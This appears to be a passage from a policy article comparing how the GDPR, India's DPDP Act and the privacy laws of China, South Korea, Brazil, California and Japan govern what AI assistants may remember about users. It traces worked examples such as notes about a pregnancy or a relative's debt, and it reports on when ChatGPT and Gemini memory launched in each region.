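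The draft also notes that providers may use memory for product development as well as for continuity, which makes it harder to separate remembering a user from training on her data. It adds that better personalisation gives people a reason to disclose more. It takes a position similar to the EU Court's on sensitive data, which is that details that look harmless can together reveal someone's health or beliefs, even if nobody set out to collect such information. It recommends safeguards such as strict purpose limitation and limits on profiling, and says that a company that cannot reduce the risks enough may have to abandon the feature. But its discussion of lawful processing doesn't specify which legal ground memory requires.

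### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon write part of the answer into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, whose Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests for AI. The member states resisted at first, and in April 2026 the Brussels news service Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that includes the provision as Article 88bis, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

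According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the new article would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Public debate has mostly been about training, but remembering users is part of operating an assistant, so the article would probably cover memory too.

Readers of the text disagree about how much it would change. Cornelißen thinks it would give a common but disputed practice a firm legal basis and leave the balancing test in place, since that test is part of Article 6(1)(f). ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, which analysed the earlier version, similarly concluded that it "clarifies, but it does not transform". The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues instead in *AI* (2026) that the law would automatically assume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company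 uses AI, and calls this "digital expropriation".

If Cornelißen describes the wording correctly, the narrower reading is better, because a reference to Article 6(1)(f) includes its balancing test. The article would then mainly settle that AI can be a legitimate interest, which the EDPB has already accepted for conversational agents. But noyb's concern has some basis, because a company that can cite an article written for AI will find it easier to argue that the balance favours it, and a cautious regulator may be slower to disagree.

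Noyb and Cornelißen also differ over safeguards. The text refers to the right to object and the duty to take protective measures. Noyb says that both already apply, while Cornelißen reports that they would apply to AI whatever the legal ground for using the data. That would extend the right to object, which does not currently cover uses based on a contract. A ChatGPT user could then object to memory even where OpenAI relied on its contract with her. Objecting to memory would also achieve more than objecting to training, because a provider can delete a note from memory, whereas there is no obvious way, according to ztfr.eu, to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

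The Council's exception for special-category data would cover little of what assistants remember about users. According to Cornelißen, it applies to sensitive data that gets into training material incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A note that an assistant writes to remember a user's pregnancy is not incidental, so the provider would still need explicit consent.

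For notes on a user's device, the member states want to keep the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive and spell out more exceptions. One covers a service the user has expressly requested, including its functions. A phone maker could argue that memory is a function of the agent its customer requested. Zhang and Zhu had suggested a similar clarification, but they attached it to the Commission's plan to move the cookie rule into the GDPR, which the Council rejected. If the exceptions become law, countries would have 24 months to adopt them.

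The Council also wants to make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access to personal data. Depending on the final wording, this could make it harder to repeat Dash and colleagues' audit, which relied on users obtaining their own records.

According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can start only then. The outcome is open. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. According to Cornelißen, the German government mainly objects that the text protects trade secrets too weakly. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament. In November a coalition of campaign groups urged lawmakers not to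 sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

### The notes from the meal plan

Suppose the woman who asked for a meal plan lives in France and her assistant stores its notes on the provider's servers. As of December 2026, the legal grounds for storing them differ from note to note.

A provider needs a user's explicit consent to save the note "The user is pregnant", even if she volunteered the fact or the note protects her from unsafe food. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only to people who are unable to consent. Saving "avoid raw-milk cheese and swordfish until March" instead also requires explicit consent, because that note points to the pregnancy almost as clearly. If she has not agreed, the assistant should use the fact only in the current chat.

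**"The user's brother is in debt."** The provider can't rely on contract to store this note, because it has no contract with the brother, and his sister can't consent for him. That leaves legitimate interests, but a meal planner doesn't need the note. A general assistant might have a better case if she often asked how to help him, but he has no reason to expect a company he has never dealt with to keep a record of his finances. A note about his cancer would be even harder to justify, because the provider would need explicit consent from someone it has no contact with.

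The note "Money is tight" is not special-category data, so the provider could try to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The user benefits from a cheaper menu if the inference is right. But she never said money was tight, the inference may be wrong, and she may not know the note exists. The provider could fix most of this by asking whether she would like cheap recipes and saving her answer.

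A profile such as "expecting a baby, cooking on a budget" combines health data with an inference about money. The provider needs explicit consent for the whole profile unless the system can leave out the pregnancy when it builds the profile. On a strict reading of *Meta*, the provider also needs explicit consent for the transcript that the profile came from, even if the user would like to keep it for the recipes.

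If a user says that she dislikes mushrooms, the provider could save that without her consent on the basis of legitimate interests, or of contract if she had asked it to remember. But if the assistant kept its notes on her phone, then on Zhang and Zhu's reading it would need her consent, unless memory was part of the service she had asked for.

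## What may an assistant remember under India's consent-first law?

India's DPDP Act allows a provider to save personal data only with consent or for a use listed in section 7. That list includes neither legitimate interests nor a general contract ground, so a provider could not save the note about mushrooms on the basis of legitimate interests, as it could in France. Once most of the Act takes effect on 13 May 2027, a provider will need consent for nearly everything its assistant saves without being asked. A note the user asks for probably needs no separate consent, even if it is about her health.

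The law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas notes in *Of Consent and Lawful Uses* (2023) that successive drafts of India's data-protection law have made consent the primary basis for processing personal data. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 applies to companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in India, so it covers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Latham & Watkins warns in *India’s Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs. the GDPR* (2026) that companies may have to adapt their existing privacy programmes.

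### Notice and consent

A provider that asks for consent must give the user a notice before or with the request. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), issued by India's IT ministry (MeitY), require the notice to make sense on its own, so the provider can't bury it in the terms of service. The notice must itemise the personal data, state the purpose and describe the specific service or use the data enables. It must also include a link through which the user can withdraw consent, exercise her other rights and complain to the Data Protection Board, the new regulator. She can choose to read the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution.

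Itemising is harder for an assistant's provider than for a bank that wants a name, an address and an identity number, because the provider doesn't know in advance what people will tell the assistant. The provider could list categories, such as "food preferences" and "health conditions you mention", but the Rules leave open whether that is enough. Asking in the chat ("Shall I save that you're vegetarian?") would be safer but would interrupt people often, given how frequently ChatGPT saved memories in Dash and colleagues' sample.

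Section 6 of the law, published on the government's legislation website, India Code, requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and the user must give it through "a clear affirmative action". Memory that is on by default fails this test, because a user who leaves a setting alone has taken no action. In a dispute, the company must prove that it gave notice and obtained consent.

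Section 6 also limits consent to the data necessary for the stated purpose. The Act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks a user for permission to use her data for medical services and to access her phone's contact list. She agrees to both, but her consent counts only for the medical services because the app doesn't need her contacts to provide telemedicine.

A provider that says it saves facts "to plan your meals" could not store the user's employer or her political views, even if she had ticked a box that mentioned them. But if the stated purpose is "to personalise future answers", almost any fact is arguably necessary, so the limit excludes very little. The protection depends on how narrowly a provider must define its purpose. The Rules require a specific description of the service, which suggests that "personalisation" alone is too vague.

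If a user consented before the Act takes effect, the provider may continue processing her data until she withdraws consent, provided it sends her a notice as soon as is reasonably practicable. A provider that switched memory on without asking has no earlier consent to rely on, so it would have to ask those users or find a ground in section 7 that applies.

### Data that the user volunteers

Section 7 lists nine permitted uses of personal data without consent. Most concern the state, court orders, public emergencies or employment. One covers medical emergencies, which might let an assistant use the fact that someone is pregnant in a crisis, but not store it for suggesting menus. Only section 7(a) could allow an assistant to remember things for everyday use. It covers data that a person has "voluntarily provided" for a specified purpose, unless she has indicated that she doesn't consent.

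In one of the Act's two examples, a customer gives a pharmacy her details and asks it to text her a receipt. The pharmacy may use those details to send it. In the other, a person messages an estate agent for help finding a flat. The agent may use her details for the search but must stop once she says she no longer needs help.

"Remember that I'm vegetarian" fits these examples well, because the user provides the fact herself and wants the assistant to remember it. The estate agent's search also suggests that section 7(a) can cover an ongoing task. If the woman with the meal plan asked for weekly menus until her baby was born, the assistant could probably remember the pregnancy from week to week.

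If she mentions it only when asking for one week's menu, she has provided it for that menu. Using it months later in a conversation about holidays serves a different purpose. A provider might reply that its notice can widen the purpose, since the Act defines "specified purpose" as the one mentioned in the notice. The provider could announce at sign-up that it may save anything users type for later conversations, then treat everyone who keeps typing as having volunteered their data for that purpose.

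This argument goes too far, because if a notice followed by silence were enough, hardly any chatbot company would need the affirmative consent that section 6 describes. The definition also fits section 7(a) poorly, because the Act requires a notice only with a request for consent, and neither the pharmacy nor the estate agent in the Act's examples gives one. Singh (2026), in *The consent that was not*, counts voluntarily disclosed information among the exceptions that may together be "wide enough to swallow the rule". A narrow reading of section 7(a) would avoid that, and the Act's examples support it. But the section is not yet in force, so no regulator has had to apply it.

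Zaman and Hoque found that users in India and elsewhere had asked ChatGPT to save few of the entries in its memory. On the narrow reading, section 7(a) therefore covers only a small part of what ChatGPT has been saving.

Users have a right to a summary of the data in notes saved under section 7(a), and to have that data corrected or erased, because sections 11 and 12 treat section 7(a) as a form of consent. These rights do not extend to data that a company holds under the other eight uses.

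### The meal-plan notes in India

Suppose the woman lives in Pune and the Act is fully in force. The table compares her position with that of a user in France whose notes are on the provider's servers.

| Note | France (GDPR) | India (DPDP Act, from May 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| "The user is pregnant", from a passing remark | Explicit consent | Consent after an itemised notice |
| "The user is pregnant", saved at her request | Explicit consent, which her request may itself express | Probably section 7(a) |
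| "The user dislikes mushrooms", from a passing remark | Probably legitimate interests | Consent after an itemised notice |
| "Money is tight", inferred | Legitimate interests, but doubtful | Consent after a notice that mentions inferences |
| "The user's brother is in debt" | Legitimate interests, but weak | No ground unless he consents |

India's DPDP Act treats the pregnancy and the mushrooms the same way because it has no special category for sensitive data. Sensitivity matters mainly when the government decides which companies should have extra duties and when the Board sets a penalty. India's current 2011 rules single out sensitive personal data, but they will lapse when the new regime takes full effect, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *A New Dawn*. India will then be stricter than the EU about trivial facts and perhaps more lenient about health data that users ask an assistant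 to remember.

Section 7(a) can't cover the conclusion that money is tight, because the user never provided it. The conclusion is still personal data, since the Act covers any data about an identifiable individual and defines data to include opinions. As in France, asking her would solve most of the problem.

The note about the brother is the hardest to justify. Consent has to come from the person the data is about, and section 7(a) applies only if that person provided the data. The brother hasn't consented or provided the data himself. His sister may talk about him as she likes, because the Act exempts individuals who use personal data for personal or domestic purposes, but the exemption doesn't mention companies that help them. Indian law has no equivalent of the "legitimate interests" basis that Google relies on for such remarks in Europe.

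Read literally, the Act might even stop the assistant from answering a woman who asks, "How can I help my brother with his debts?" A provider could argue that the assistant is only her tool while it answers, so the domestic exemption covers the exchange. This argument is plausible for a single reply, but much less so for a note that the company keeps and uses in later answers.

Storing the notes on her phone would not require additional consent under the DPDP Act, which has no equivalent of the EU's cookie rule.

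### A year in the archive

Even if the woman deletes a note, the provider may have to keep a copy. Rule 8(3) requires a company to keep personal data, "associated traffic data" (technical records of communications) and other logs for at least one year from the date of processing. The company must then erase them unless another law or a government notification requires it to keep them longer. MeitY gives the example of an e-book shop, which must keep a customer's order details, personal data and logs for at least a year after the purchase, even if she deletes her account.

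A schedule to the Rules lists three purposes for this archive: state use of the data for national sovereignty or security, functions and disclosures under Indian law, and assessments of which companies should have extra duties. Authorised officials can demand information for the same purposes. If disclosing a demand could harm national security, the government can forbid the company to tell the user. Personalisation is not on the list, so a provider cannot use the archive to keep personalising responses with a deleted memory.

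The government added Rule 8(3) after the public consultation. The January 2025 draft required one-year retention only for logs and data needed to detect and investigate unauthorised access, as Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* reports. Bar and Bench reads Rule 8(3) as covering all personal data and logs from any processing. Mondaq's *A closer look at the DPDP Rules 2025* ties it to specified purposes such as lawful requests, which could allow for keeping less data. Aparajitha's letter, *Recommendations Regarding Rule 8(3) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, asks for clarification.

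The e-book example favours the broad reading, because the shop keeps everything without knowing whether an official will ever want it. Under that reading, Google would have to keep Gemini chats in India for at least a year even with activity saving off, instead of 72 hours, and OpenAI would have to keep logs of deleted memories there for at least a year instead of 30 days.

It is also unclear when the year begins. The Act counts retrieval and use as processing, so the year may restart each time the assistant reads the note about the pregnancy. Storage is processing too, so on a literal reading the year would never end. The Board will presumably have to choose a definite event, such as the last use of the note. The GDPR has no such general minimum and bars controllers from keeping identifiable data longer than their purposes require.

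### Users under 18

Indian law treats everyone under 18 as a child, and a provider must get verifiable consent from a parent before using any of a child's personal data. ELP's *Verifiable consent for processing personal data of children under the DPDP Act* (2026) notes that this covers many teenagers whom other countries treat as independent users. The law firm lists creating an account and personalising content among the activities that need this consent. A 16-year-old in Pune would therefore need a parent's consent before her first logged-in chat, even with memory off.

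Under the GDPR, the age limit applies only where an online service relies on consent. The limit is 16, though member states may lower it to 13. A 16-year-old in France can therefore agree on her own to let an assistant remember things about her.

If the parent already has an account, the Rules let the provider verify her using reliable details of her identity and age that it holds. Otherwise, she can supply those details or a digital token from an authorised body, for example through a government-approved digital locker. This check establishes that she is an identifiable adult, but not that she is the child's parent. The Rules also don't specify how a provider should discover that a user is a child. In all four of their worked examples, the child or the parent volunteers that the user is a child.

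Gaur (2026), in *Protecting children in the digital age*, doubts that parental consent will mean much, because many parents don't know how platforms use data and approve requests mechanically. Kennedy (2026), in *What India's Online Child Safety Rules Must Get Right*, accepts that young children need guidance but objects to parental consent as the only route to access. Assistants raise a further difficulty because the Act includes a child's parents in its definition of Data Principal, which implies that they can use the right to a summary of her data. If they can, a teenager's parents may learn that she asked an assistant about depression.

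Section 9(3) also prohibits tracking, behavioural monitoring and targeted advertising directed at children, even with parental consent. The Act doesn't define tracking or behavioural monitoring. A note that a pupil prefers explanations in Hindi seems unlikely to qualify, but a profile that an assistant keeps updating from all her conversations probably does.

The exemptions in the Rules support a fairly broad reading of the ban. Schools may track and monitor pupils for educational activities or for safety, and they would not need that exemption if the ban did not cover following a pupil's progress. An assistant that records a pupil's recurring mistakes in algebra may therefore be monitoring her too. A school that runs its own tutoring assistant could use the exemption. A general AI company could not, because it is not an educational institution, even if half its teenage users use the assistant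 for homework.

Other exemptions cover healthcare, childcare and school transport, and allow anyone to use a child's real-time location for her safety. Two are more useful to AI companies. One lets a provider use a child's data to keep harmful information, services or advertisements from her, and the other lets it check whether a user is a child. In both cases the provider may use only as much data as it needs. These two exemptions would support a note that the user is under 18, which the assistant could use to filter its answers, but they don't obviously support a running record of her moods.

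The government can also lower the age limit for a particular company whose use of children's data is "verifiably safe". In 2026, it issued a Removal of Difficulties Order that, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026), clarifies consent for children and people with disabilities, as well as data audits. Section 43 allows such orders only if they are consistent with the Act, so this one cannot lawfully remove the parental consent requirement or the ban on tracking. Until the Board or a court defines tracking, a cautious provider would leave memory off for Indian users under 18.

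### Consent Managers and the empty Board

India is also creating Consent Managers, registered companies that give people one place to grant, review and withdraw consent to different companies' uses of their data. A Consent Manager must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees), avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that use the data, and act in the user's interest. It must keep a record of consents for at least seven years but must not be able to read the data those consents cover.

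For someone who uses several assistants, a Consent Manager could be more convenient than searching through each one's settings, but it wouldn't tell her what they remember. Its record might show that she agreed to ChatGPT's memory in June and withdrew in August, but not that ChatGPT had noted her pregnancy. The examples in the Rules involve banks exchanging account statements, where the data is a known document. A Consent Manager can also handle consent only for companies that have joined its platform, and the Rules don't expressly require companies to join.

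The largest providers may face additional duties. The government can designate a company a Significant Data Fiduciary based on factors such as the volume and sensitivity of its data and the risk to people's rights or to electoral democracy. The company must then appoint a data-protection officer based in India and hire an independent auditor. Every twelve months it must carry out an audit and an impact assessment, with the main findings going to the Board. It must also check that its software is unlikely to endanger users' rights, and it may have to keep certain data in India.

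An assistant with many millions of Indian users is an obvious candidate for designation as a Significant Data Fiduciary. If its auditors planted facts in its memory, deleted them and then asked about them, as Jarin and colleagues did, the Board would learn more than it could from a privacy policy. The Rules don't require that test, and the duties that come with designation don't start until May 2027.

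The Act is taking effect in three stages. The provisions that set up the Board took effect in November 2025. Registration of Consent Managers opened a year later, when the ministry launched an online application portal, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). The rules on notice, consent, children, users' rights and penalties take effect on 13 May 2027.

The Board must approve Consent Managers, but it had no members in mid-November, so companies could apply but nobody could register them. The ministry had invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May, but an official said on 14 November that the appointments were still not final, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, pointed out that courts had already been referring litigants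 to the Board by August. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asked whether the Board was ready for the Consent Managers.

Once the Board is working, a user with a complaint must first go through the provider's grievance procedure, which may take up to 90 days. The Board can then impose a penalty if it finds a significant breach. The maximum is ₹50 crore (500 million rupees, very roughly €5 million) for using data without valid consent, ₹150 crore for neglecting the duties of a Significant Data Fiduciary, ₹200 crore for breaking the rules on children, and ₹250 crore for inadequate security.

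These sums are small for a company like Google. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers may worry more about section 37, which lets the government block a service on the Board's advice after the Board has penalised the company at least twice. Penalties go to the state, and the DPDP Act gives users no right to compensation.

### Can AI assistants comply?

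Some of the difficulties are practical, and a provider can address them by asking before it saves, letting users choose categories of memory, and turning memory off for children. These measures would make assistants less convenient but still possible to offer.

Remarks about other people are a more serious problem, because showing the user a consent screen cannot solve it. People can hardly ask for advice about their families without revealing something about them. A rule that requires a brother's consent before the assistant can discuss his debts is unworkable if taken literally, and companies will probably ignore it or hope that the Board interprets the domestic exemption broadly. Singh's objection that the exceptions are too wide is convincing for voluntarily disclosed data, but there are too few exceptions for remarks about other people.

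The Act's defenders have a reasonable case too. PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), from the government's press office, calls the system "practical and innovation-friendly" and cites its plain language, its phased introduction and the 6,915 submissions to the consultation. The submissions are little support for Rule 8(3), because it was not in the draft. But the plain language is an advantage, and the pharmacy and telemedicine examples settle some questions that the GDPR leaves to a balancing test. Singh also reports the defenders' argument that no modern privacy law can function on consent alone, and agrees that it has merit. For AI assistants, that argument supports adding a use to section 7 to cover what people say about others.

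The government could fix part of this without going back to Parliament. It can exempt startups and other companies from the duties on notice and erasure, among others. For five years after the Act commences, it can also exempt any class of companies from any provision. An exemption for AI providers would let the assistant talk about the brother's debts. But unless the government attached conditions, the exemption would protect him less than the GDPR does, because nobody would have to weigh his interests against the company's.

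## How do other countries' rules, and the products offered there, differ?

California and Japan let a provider turn memory on by default, as long as it tells users what it does with their data. In Brazil and South Korea, a provider can probably do so for ordinary preferences but not for health data, much as in the European Union. China is closer to India, since the provider of a general-purpose assistant there most likely needs consent before turning memory on.

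Products only partly follow this pattern. OpenAI and Google released memory for ChatGPT and Gemini later in Europe than in the United States, but neither company appears to have blamed data-protection law for the delay. Google has since launched Gemini's memory in the UK, switched on by default.

### California and other American states

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the rules depend on the state. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which applies to larger businesses, doesn't require a company to have a legal ground for using personal information. The company must tell people which categories it collects, why, and how long it keeps them. It may then use the information for those purposes if the use is reasonably necessary and proportionate. These rules don't require a company to keep an assistant's memory off until the user turns it on.

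The CCPA's best-known opt-out lets people stop a company from selling their personal information or sharing it for advertising based on their activity across other companies' services. Keeping notes for the company's own assistant is neither, so this opt-out doesn't turn memory off.

Californians can also tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, such as data on health, religion or immigration status. But the company may use that information for a service that an average customer would reasonably expect. The right also applies only if the company is using the information to infer characteristics about the person. If the woman with the meal plan lived in San Francisco and made this request, the assistant might still be allowed to plan meals around her pregnancy.

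Inferences get better protection, at least formally. The conclusion that money is tight counts as personal information if the provider uses it to profile her, and Loomba and Leong note that the CCPA gives her a right to correct inaccurate information. The right to delete is narrower because it covers only information the business collected "from the consumer". Read literally, this excludes conclusions the assistant drew. It also means her brother couldn't use this right to have the note about his debt erased, since she supplied it, though he could ask what the company holds about him.

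Some other states are stricter than California. Virginia and Colorado require consent before a company uses sensitive data. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, including data about reproductive health and anything an algorithm infers about health from other data. If an assistant inferred from a user's questions about folic acid that she was pregnant, the company would probably need her consent to keep that inference if she lived in Seattle, but not if she lived in San Francisco.

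### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since November 2021. Article 13 allows a company to use personal information with consent or in a few other situations, such as when the use is necessary for a contract with the individual. It does not include legitimate interests as a basis (official English text, reproduced in China Daily's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021).

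Another of the situations can look like India's rule on volunteered data, but it covers only information that people have made public themselves. The English phrase "disclosed by the individual himself" could be read to include anything a user types into a chat. The Chinese text, printed below the translation in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (Creemers and Webster, 2021), uses the word *gongkai*, meaning to make public, which doesn't describe a remark in a private conversation with an assistant.

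Contract and consent are the remaining legal bases for everyday memory. The contract argument has the same weakness as in Europe. Consent must be voluntary, explicit and fully informed, and the company must ask again if it changes the purpose or the kinds of data. It can't refuse service to someone who says no unless it needs the data to provide the service, so a chatbot company couldn't make memory a condition of using a general assistant.

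China requires separate consent for sensitive information, with an open-ended definition that covers anything whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity or endanger the person or their property. Examples include health, religion and financial accounts. The pregnancy clearly qualifies. The brother's debt isn't special-category data in Europe but may qualify as sensitive in China, and only he could consent to its use.

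When a user withdraws consent, the company must delete her information without waiting for a request. If deletion is technically difficult, the company may only store and secure it.

In July 2026, China added rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They apply to companion apps, but not to work assistants, tutoring or question-answering services that involve no such interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The rules might or might not apply to a general assistant, depending on how people use it and how its maker promotes it.

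The new rules, which City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates into Japanese in full, don't specify whether memory may be on by default. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat history. Unless a law provides otherwise, providers may not share conversations with third parties without clear consent, or train models on sensitive information in them without separate consent.

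An earlier draft would have required separate consent for training on any conversation data, sensitive or not. The Cyberspace Administration of China consulted on that draft from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Under the final version, a companion app may be able to train on a user's dislike of mushrooms without separate consent, but it would need that consent to train on the fact that she is pregnant.

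The maximum fine under the companion rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), while the Personal Information Protection Law allows up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual revenue for serious breaches. Both sets of rules matter mainly to Chinese companies, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer their assistants in mainland China. Latham & Watkins also think the companion rules are unlikely to apply to providers abroad.

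### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has a stricter version of legitimate interests than the GDPR. Article 15 requires the company's interest to clearly take precedence over the person's rights, while the GDPR only requires that it not be outweighed. The use must also stay within a reasonable scope. The Act also allows uses that are necessary for a contract, and since September 2023 they no longer have to be "unavoidably" necessary. A company that relies on a ground other than consent must be able to prove that it didn't need consent.

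A note about mushrooms might pass this test. A running profile drawn from many conversations would be less likely to pass, since the company would have to show that its interest in having the profile clearly outweighs the user's interests. Data about health, beliefs, political opinions and sex life requires separate consent. Users can have their data erased unless another law requires the company to collect it.

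The Korean regulator has rejected vague consent in a chatbot case. Scatter Lab ran an app that analysed people's private KakaoTalk messages for signs of affection, then used the messages to build a chatbot called Lee Luda. The company mentioned "new service development" in its privacy policy and treated logging in as agreement. The regulator found that users couldn't have expected this use from that phrase, and in April 2021 it fined the company about 103 million won, a little over $90,000. The case was about training, but a provider that asked for consent to remember things "to improve your experience" would invite the same objection.

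Brazil's general data-protection law, the LGPD, resembles the GDPR. Article 7 lists consent, contract and legitimate interests among ten legal grounds for processing personal data. A company relying on legitimate interests may use only the data it strictly needs and must respect the person's legitimate expectations. An assistant's ordinary notes about a user would probably meet these conditions if the user can see and refuse them.

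For sensitive data, Article 11 requires consent that is specific and set apart from other text. The exceptions don't include legitimate interests. One exception covers exercising rights under a contract, but the company must show that the use is indispensable, which is difficult for a feature that users can turn off. The article also applies when ordinary data reveals something sensitive and could harm the person, so a record of questions about morning sickness might need the same consent as a note about the pregnancy.

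The Brazilian authority's dispute with Meta gives some idea of how it might treat defaults. In July 2024, it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. Among other problems, it thought Meta had informed people poorly and made objecting too difficult. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and leave out children's data. The authority let Meta go ahead with an opt-out rather than insisting on consent. Memory is in some ways easier to defend than training on social media posts, because the user benefits from it, but private chats contain more sensitive material than most people put on Instagram.

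### Japan

Nakazaki, a lawyer at the firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, contrasts Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information with the GDPR, under which a company generally starts by identifying a legal ground for using data. In Japan, a company generally needs no consent to collect and use personal information, provided it specifies its purpose and informs the individual, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). It needs consent to collect sensitive information, pass data to third parties or change the stated purpose. If a provider's stated purposes include personalising answers, memory can be on from the start.

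Japan requires consent to collect sensitive information, but its regulator's guidelines treat a person who directly provides such information as having consented. A user who tells an assistant about her illness therefore counts as having consented to the provider collecting that information, whether or not she expected the assistant to mention it a month later. The guidelines also don't count information as sensitive if it only hints at something sensitive, such as a purchase of religious books. The EU's Court of Justice took nearly the opposite view when it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data.

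If a user mentions a brother's illness, however, the provider can't treat the brother as having consented, because he didn't provide the information himself.

Deletion is also more limited in Japan. A user can't have accurate data erased just because she has changed her mind. She needs a reason the Act recognises, for example that the company no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully, or is likely to harm her rights or legitimate interests.

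In July 2026, Japan's parliament amended the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. According to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), the changes also bind foreign companies that handle data about people in Japan while offering them goods or services. Most of the changes will take effect by 17 July 2028.

For adults, the amendments mostly loosen the rules. Companies will no longer need consent for some uses that now require it, including those that are clearly necessary for a contract or that, given the circumstances, aren't contrary to the person's intentions. Today, a provider that collected old chats to answer questions might need consent before its assistant can use them for memory, because the purpose has changed. The amendments could remove that requirement.

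Children will get stronger protection. Where the Act requires consent or notice for someone under 16, the company will in principle have to deal with a parent or other legal representative. Children will also be able to demand that a company erase their data or stop using it without meeting the usual conditions, such as showing that the company broke the law.

The amendments let the regulator impose financial penalties directly for the first time, but this seems unlikely to have much effect on what assistants remember. A penalty requires, among other things, that the company received money or other consideration connected with the violation and that more than 1,000 people were affected. Penalties also apply only to certain breaches. A&O Shearman's list of these includes improper use of data and unlawful disclosure to third parties, but not breaches of the rule on consent for sensitive information.

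### The rules side by side

The table covers notes that an assistant saves on the provider's servers without being asked. When a user says "remember this", the case for consent is stronger almost everywhere.

| Place | Legal ground for an ordinary note | May memory be on by default? | Sensitive data | Right to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Consent, contract or legitimate interests | Probably, for ordinary notes | Explicit consent | Yes, with exceptions |
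| India (from May 2027) | Consent or a use listed in the Act | No | Same rules as other data | Yes, but the provider may have to archive a copy for a year or more |
| China | Consent, or necessity for a contract | Probably not | Separate consent | Yes, including after withdrawal |
| South Korea | Consent, contract, or interests that clearly take precedence | Possibly, for ordinary notes | Separate consent | Yes, unless another law requires the data |
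| Brazil | Consent, contract or legitimate interests | Probably, for ordinary notes | Specific, highlighted consent | Yes, if the data is held by consent, excessive or unlawful |
| California | None, but notice is required | Yes | Allowed, with a partial right to limit its use | Yes, for data collected from the user |
| Japan | None, but a stated purpose is required | Yes | Consent to collect it, normally implied if the user provides it | Only for certain reasons |

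A provider that wanted one set of defaults worldwide could come fairly close by saving ordinary preferences and leaving out sensitive subjects until the user agrees. Claude's memory already works roughly like this. This design would still fall short in India, and probably in China, because both restrict saving even ordinary preferences like the note about mushrooms.

### When memory reached each country

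OpenAI began testing memory with a small number of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). In April it gave the feature to all Plus subscribers except those in Europe and South Korea. By September, free users had it too.

That September announcement lists no excluded countries, but this is weak evidence of where memory was available, because the same page also omits exclusions that applied later. The donated records that Dash and colleagues studied are better evidence. Many of the participants lived in Europe, so saved memory had evidently reached users there.

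The next delay came with chat-history recall. OpenAI launched it for paying users on 10 April 2025 but left out the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK and Switzerland, The Decoder reported. About four weeks later, OpenAI extended the feature to those countries but kept it off by default. Elsewhere, people who already had memory on got it automatically. This is the clearest case among the main assistants of a default that differs by region, and it matches the difference between European and Californian law quite well.

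The June 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory may not have reached Europe either. *The Compliance Trap in ChatGPT Dreaming V3*, a blog post from that month, reports that it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's help page confirms only that memory features and controls vary by region, without giving a list.

Google took longer to bring Gemini's memory to Europe. It offered recall of past chats to paying subscribers in February 2025. In August it launched a broader version, on by default, in "select countries", according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. PPC Land reported that Google excluded the EU, the UK and Switzerland, as well as users under 18 everywhere. Google later turned the feature on by default in Canada, where federal privacy law relies on consent but accepts implied consent for less sensitive information.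 In February 2026, the feature reached free users worldwide except in Europe, according to 9to5Google (2026).

Google brought Gemini's new personalisation features to the UK on 29 April 2026. Its announcement, *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, described the setting as "on by default", with a switch to turn it off. The Decoder reported the same default for Europe. According to a machine-generated summary by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' policies, Google changed its privacy notice on 30 April. It removed a sentence that had limited personalisation to places outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and added memory to the features that require consent. Google's current notice does list memory under consent.

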